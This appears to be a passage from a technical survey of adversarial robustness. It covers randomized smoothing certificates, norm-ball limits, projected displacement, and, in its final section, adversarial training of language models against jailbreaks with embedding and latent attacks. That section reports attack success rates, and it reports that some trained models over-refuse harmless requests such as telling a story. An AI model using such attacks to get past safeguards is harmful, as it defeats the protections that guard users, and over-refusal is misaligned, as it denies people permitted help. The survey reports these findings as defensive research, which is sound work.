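4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a label that won the first count partly by luck would have an inflated share in that count. The fourth step cautiously assumes that all remaining votes go to a single runner-up. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 0.6 for the top label and 0.1 for the runner-up, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, but the simplified one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that one runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes, so the reduction in radius is typically small.

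Sampling also reduces the certified radius. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree at $\sigma = 0.1$, the lower bound is about 0.987 and the radius is 0.22. If the same share of only 100 copies agree, the bound falls to 0.91 and the radius to 0.13. Even when all copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies, $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 and $4.35\sigma$ for a million.

The guarantee is statistical, so for each image the procedure has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius that is too large. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this procedure, with 10,000 copies in the second step.

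The count has to include every noisy copy. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that discard some copies, such as those classified with low confidence. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and 90% of the rest agree, the winning label has only 9% of all copies. In one of their examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 when it uses the share among retained copies, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published filter. Dividing by the total number of copies restores a valid guarantee.

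An attacker can still stop the classifier from answering. Inside the certified radius the correct class keeps its lead, but the attacker may be able to reduce that lead until a small sample isn't enough to confirm it. A classifier that requires a clear lead will then abstain.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. High certified accuracy requires a base classifier that classifies noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training.

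A later method does not require training a classifier on noisy inputs. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an off-the-shelf classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this method again in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, and the table compares their results with those from 2019.

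| Dataset | Method | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 | Certified at $\ell_2$ radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise training (2019) | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% |
| | | 0.5 | 66% | 43% | 22% |
| | | 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 22% |
| | Diffusion denoiser | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| | | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
| ImageNet | Noise training (2019) | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
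| | | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| | | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% |
| | Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

The best score at a radius of 0.5 has risen by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. The 2019 ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so they could be off by a few points. The newer results used a tenth as many noisy copies as the older ones, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.

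These scores are far below those of networks tested only with attacks. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best score under AutoAttack is about 87%, compared with a certified 57%. The AutoAttack score is an upper bound on one classifier's robust accuracy and the certified score is a lower bound on another's, so we can't tell from the gap which classifier is more robust.

The main alternative to smoothing in $\ell_2$ gives certificates without sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output never changes by more than the input does, in Euclidean length. The gap between the top two scores then gives a certified radius after a single pass through the network. With generated training images, the largest CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius,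 so it is at most 55.8% at 0.5. Smoothing does slightly better at that radius but has lower clean accuracy.

On ImageNet the difference is much larger. Hu and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of this type of network by about 8 points at a radius of 1, but only to 22.4%, compared with 52.4% for smoothing with a denoiser.

### Computation and the choice of noise

Sun and colleagues took about 14 seconds on a single graphics processor to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images takes about 39 hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per ImageNet image, which took 0.15 seconds. Their classifier reached 65% accuracy but abstained on 12% of the images.

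Lin and colleagues cut the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten by replacing most of the network with a linear approximation and sampling from the output distribution it predicts. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but a confidence bound on those samples covers only the sampling error. The guarantee also depends on how well the approximation matches the network's real votes, so I would not rank the method's scores alongside those in the table.

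Increasing $\sigma$ allows larger radii because $R$ is proportional to $\sigma$, but stronger noise also hides details that the base classifier needs. More computation does not remove this trade-off. In the table, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 with a denoiser lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 48.0% and raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from zero to 19.3%.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker might then change the choice of $\sigma$ instead of the label, so the method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed $\sigma$.

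This outperformed an earlier method with variable noise at most radii, but has only a limited advantage over a fixed $\sigma$. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned version certified 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.8% at 1.25, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 49.5% and 19.5%. The variable version did better at 1.75, where a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 can't certify anything with 10,000 copies. It is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs a single classifier for a wide range of radii.

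### Why the guarantee is weak in $\ell_\infty$

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ on $n$ inputs has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. An $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 2.3/255.

On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the customary $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75 is 8.8%, whereas the best network keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, the $\ell_2$ radius has to be 6.1 to cover 4/255, but a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies at $\sigma = 1$ certifies a radius of only 3.2.

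Other noise distributions can help in some norms. For example, Li and colleagues certify $\ell_1$ radii with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. But three papers from 2020 proved that no choice of noise solves the problem in $\ell_\infty$. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), a method that uses only how often the base classifier is right under noise cannot certify useful accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ radii beyond the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gaussian noise already reaches that limit, up to a constant factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also concludes that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as the dimension grows.

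*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius $\epsilon$ and an image with $n$ pixels, the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ on 99% of the pixels. An image with four times as many pixels needs noise twice as strong. Since brightness has a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the picture.

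How soon this happens depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise partly averages out. If the extra pixels were exact copies, $\sigma$ could grow like $\sqrt{n}$ without losing information, and the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius would stay the same. In real photographs, the extra pixels are only partly redundant.

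The limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* applies only to certificates based on that single probability. A method that collected more information about the base classifier could in principle certify larger radii. The paper also suggests looking for smoothing schemes designed for more than two classes.

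## What does robustness inside the ball say about changes outside it?

Robust risk measures only the losses inside the ball. A network could have zero robust risk and still fail on every input just outside the ball, so only experiments can show how far its robustness extends. The results depend heavily on the kind of change.

### Larger radii and other norms

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond its $\ell_\infty$ training radius, but it seemed to do better in $\ell_2$, a norm not used in its training. Under PGD, it kept quite good accuracy up to an $\ell_2$ length of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels white. At that length, some of the altered digits could confuse people. However, the network thresholds its pixels, which flattens the gradient that PGD follows, so another attack might have found more errors.

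*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One was trained on PGD examples with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and the other with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. From the third row of the table on, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both the attack in that row and attacks inside its training ball.

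| Attack | Trained in $\ell_\infty$ | Trained in $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| Inside the training ball | 47.5% | 66.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 12/255 | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1 | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 47.5% | 66.5% |
| Slight spatial distortion | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| All of these | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Increasing the $\ell_\infty$ radius by half lowered the first network's accuracy by 19 points. The second network's accuracy was only 6.4% at that radius, because an $\ell_\infty$ change of 12/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 2.6, five times its training radius. Recolouring caused almost no errors beyond those that attacks inside the training ball had already caused. Spatial distortion, which shifts parts of the image by small distances, made both networks misclassify nearly every image.

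A defender who expects attacks in several norms can train against all of them. The highest loss over a union of balls is the largest of the maxima over the individual balls, so one method is to attack each image once per norm and train on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss. Dai and colleagues cite papers from 2019 and 2020 that extended adversarial training to such unions. Each extra norm requires another attack on every image, and the training still covers only the kinds of change that the defender included.

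### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues also asked when robustness should carry over to an attack that the defender did not foresee. Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that training covers around $x$, and $T(x)$ a larger set that contains it and that the attacker actually uses. Split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier that works on the features. The variation of $h$ over $T$ is the largest distance between the features of two inputs in $T(x)$, averaged over the data:

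$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

The bound on the extra risk is then

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The proof is short. Take the worst input in $S(x)$ and the worst input in $T(x)$. Both lie in $T(x)$, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum inside the formula for $V$. The difference between their losses is at most $\rho\sigma$ times that.

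The defender doesn't know $T$ and so cannot compute $V(h,T)$, but can reduce the variation over $S$ and hope that the variation over $T$ falls too. For linear feature extractors and $p$-norm balls, Dai and colleagues proved that the variation over $T$ is at most a constant times the variation over $S$ if the extractor does not stretch some directions far more than others.

The results for neural networks are only measurements, taken on 315 saved versions of a network for each training ball. Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ radius from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. Expanding an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 to include the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 multiplied it by up to 16. For a linear network, that second factor is at most 3.5, because the $\ell_\infty$ ball fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74. The features of some networks must therefore change much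 faster outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 than inside it.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss poorly. It also limits only the increase in risk, so a constant classifier satisfies it perfectly. They still used it to derive a useful penalty, the variation over $S$. Adding this penalty to the training loss of the $\ell_\infty$ network raised accuracy under spatial distortion from 4.4% to 18.6% and accuracy under all the attacks together from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%.

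### Rotations, patches and fog

Sharif and colleagues found that even a slight rotation can move an image far outside the usual ball. A patch attack replaces a small area of the image with anything the attacker likes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of the area, but it can change 75 colour values by up to 1 each, giving a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.7. Robust accuracy at the usual radii gives no guarantee against such rotations or patches.

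Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on images degraded without an attacker, such as by fog, blur or sensor noise. Ford and colleagues, whose work on Gaussian noise was discussed earlier, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but lowered it on foggy and low-contrast ones.

A plausible reason is that training in an $\ell_\infty$ ball discourages a network from using small differences in brightness. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can erase a difference of up to 16/255, or about 0.063, between neighbouring regions by darkening the brighter one and brightening the darker one. If an object is 0.3 brighter than its background and fog reduces the contrast to a fifth, the difference falls to 0.06. An ordinary network may still use that difference, but a robust one has trained on images in which the attacker could remove differences this small.

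### Projected displacement

A norm treats all directions alike, and treats every image alike. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure of size called projected displacement, which depends on both the direction of the change and the image. A direction $u$ is unsafe at an image $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

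$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where $U(x)$ is the set of unsafe directions, $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ moves the image along $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance along $u$ at which the true label changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change of label has a threat above 1. A perfect classifier is therefore perfectly robust at a threshold of 1, which is not true of a norm ball that contains images of another class.

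Nobody knows exactly where true labels change, so the practical version estimates this from training data. It picks 50 representative images from each class and counts the direction from $x$ to each representative of another class as unsafe. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image has 49,950 unsafe directions. The method then assumes that the label changes halfway to each representative. In $\ell_2$, a threat of at most 1 then means that the altered image is at least as close to the original as to any representative of another class.

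Suppose images have only two coordinates, $x$ is at $(0,0)$, and the only image of another class is at $(4,0)$. The label is then assumed to change more than 2 away from $x$.

| Perturbation | $\ell_2$ length | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(3, 0)$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| $(-3, 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| $(0, 10)$ | 10 | 0 |

A norm ball that admits the last perturbation must also admit $(3,0)$, which crosses into the other class.

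Muthukumar and colleagues compare four changes to a photograph of a rose hip. All four have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255, so no $\ell_\infty$ radius can separate them. The threats of these changes are 0.38 for stronger colours, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another class. The order is sensible, but a threshold of 1 would wrongly exclude the motion blur.

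They also applied 30 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many forms of noise and blur, even strong ones, fell within a projected displacement threshold of 1 on average over the photographs, while some of the mildest exceeded an $\ell_\infty$ threshold of 0.5. Many of the most severe weather and digital corruptions, which remove much of the information in a picture, exceeded both thresholds.

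The unsafe changes in this test replaced one photograph with another of a different class. Subtler changes that alter the label are harder to exclude. The attack by Jacobsen and colleagues moved each pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 0.3 towards a different digit. Nearly all the pixels are black or white, so this is about 30% of the way, and the threat in that direction is about 0.6. A threshold of 1 would probably admit many of the altered digits, including some that people read as the new digit.

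The set of perturbations below a given threat is convex, so existing attacks can project onto it much as PGD projects onto a norm ball. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on robust ImageNet networks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255, then projected the resulting perturbations onto the set with a threat of at most 16/255. After projection, the best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Some increase is expected, because removing perturbations from a set cannot make the attacker stronger. An attack that respected the limit throughout its search might also have found more errors.

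### Learned measures of similarity

Another alternative to the norm is a neural network that estimates how similar two pictures look. DreamSim, one such network tuned on human judgements of similarity, separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as projected displacement did. But Muthukumar and colleagues cite several attacks on such networks, which supports Mangal and colleagues' objection to them.

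Dai and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks limited by LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal signals of an image network. It kept 64.5% accuracy under spatial distortion, which had defeated the networks trained in norm balls, but only 28.7% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of the usual radius. A stronger LPIPS-limited attack reduced its accuracy to 9.8% at half the distance used in training. Finding the worst case therefore remains a problem even with a better measure of similarity.

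### Do robust networks rely on what people rely on?

Ilyas and colleagues suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* why fragile patterns survive ordinary training. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation of each image:

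$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, since both lower the loss.

They also ran a harsher version of the experiment in which networks learned from images adversarially perturbed towards randomly chosen classes and relabelled to match. This time they perturbed every image of one class towards the same wrong class and gave it that label, so a network that relied on the visible object would misclassify normal images. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In the opposite experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy.

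Which features count as robust depends on the set $\Delta$, a "human-selected notion of similarity". Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that can flip inside the ball, but it does not require the remaining features to be the ones people use.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and searched for images that the networks would classify differently. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and assigned one to each network. They then adjusted the input of an image generator until each network gave a high probability to its assigned class. They selected 1,008 images on which the networks strongly disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

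Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images built to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85% of the time. Because Reznik and colleagues selected the images for disagreement, these figures do not measure how often networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

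The selection also fixes the average agreement over the four networks at about 50%, because two networks that give opposite answers cannot both agree with the same person. But one network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached about 86% agreement. With people's real choices, no network came close to that, even on images where all ten people agreed.

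Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make or select the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants measurably more often, though a sample of 17 could easily be too small to detect a moderate relationship.

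This is consistent with the networks being robust, because the images lie outside the balls around natural photographs. The study included no ordinary networks, so it does not show that adversarial training makes networks less like people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network disagreed.

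Some evidence from brain imaging suggests the same. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes*, used image networks to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Ordinary and robust networks predicted it about equally well, but imperceptible perturbations changed the ordinary networks' predictions far more. McNeal and Ratan Murty infer that the robust networks are better models of the brain, but this assumes that such perturbations hardly affect real brain responses, which the study did not measure.

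### Norm balls for language models

Text can't be changed gradually the way an image can. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between one token and another. A norm ball around a sentence therefore has no direct meaning.

The model's first step, however, is to turn each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put a ball around each of these vectors. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the attacker may replace it with

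$$E(v_i)+\delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Gradient steps can search this set much as PGD searches the ball around an image, but here the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely. Training then lowers the probability of that answer and raises the probability of a refusal. One variant also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

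The main benefit is speed. An earlier defence, R2D2, searched for adversarial text during training and needed about 2,570 passes through the model for each example. The embedding attack needs 20, and Xhonneux and colleagues report at least a 299-fold reduction in computation over a whole training run.

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over, at least partly, to attacks made of real text. On one model, an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after training on perturbed embeddings. On two other models, the same attack still succeeded often after training on embeddings. One version of the method produced a model that resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Training without the perturbations brought no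 gain in robustness.

The models also learned some superficial rules. Most of the harmful requests in the training set were commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands but accept polite questions, harmful or not. The R2D2 model even refused a request to tell a story. Models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests.

To explain why training on perturbed embeddings might protect a model against attacks in real text, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They trained it on perturbed embeddings, tested it on attacks against its inputs, and proved an upper bound on its error that falls as the training radius grows.

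In the simplified model, the embedding is a matrix, which stretches an input change by at most its largest singular value $s$. An embedding ball of radius $\epsilon$ therefore covers every input change of length up to $\epsilon/s$. Fu and Wang used the bound to design a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, and the penalty improved the balance between safety and usefulness on six language models. But the theory assumes continuous inputs and text is discrete, so it explains the benefit only by analogy.

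In latent adversarial training, the attacker perturbs a network's activations, the signals passed from one layer to the next, so the ball surrounds those activations instead of the inputs. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly, so training on them may produce more lasting changes than training on inputs. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses the method to keep a model's answers good when someone rephrases the prompt.

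Later methods also return to training on real text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT adds some text attacks to training on embeddings and improves robustness at a similar running time. If the embedding ball had already covered those attacks, adding them should have improved robustness very little.

The ball contains little text, and nearly all the points inside it correspond to no text. For some models, Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to 5% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, or 28 times the radius, so replacing a single token can take the prompt far outside the ball. Adding tokens to the end produces a longer sequence, which the ball does not describe.

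The effect of a given radius also depends on the scale of the model's embeddings and activations. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them would leave the answers unchanged but halve the effect of a perturbation of fixed size. Xhonneux and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring the radius relative to the size of the embeddings. Training can also change the scale of hidden activations, so it could in principle reduce an attack's effect just by making the activations larger.

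There is also no customary radius. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits the $\ell_2$ norm of activation perturbations to 6.0, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0. Because the models and layers differ, these numbers do not show which training was stricter. In these methods the radius is a setting that trades safety against usefulness, and researchers judge the result by attacking the model with real prompts. They cannot check whether the correct answer stays the same throughout the ball, as they can with altered photographs, because people cannot read a perturbed activation.
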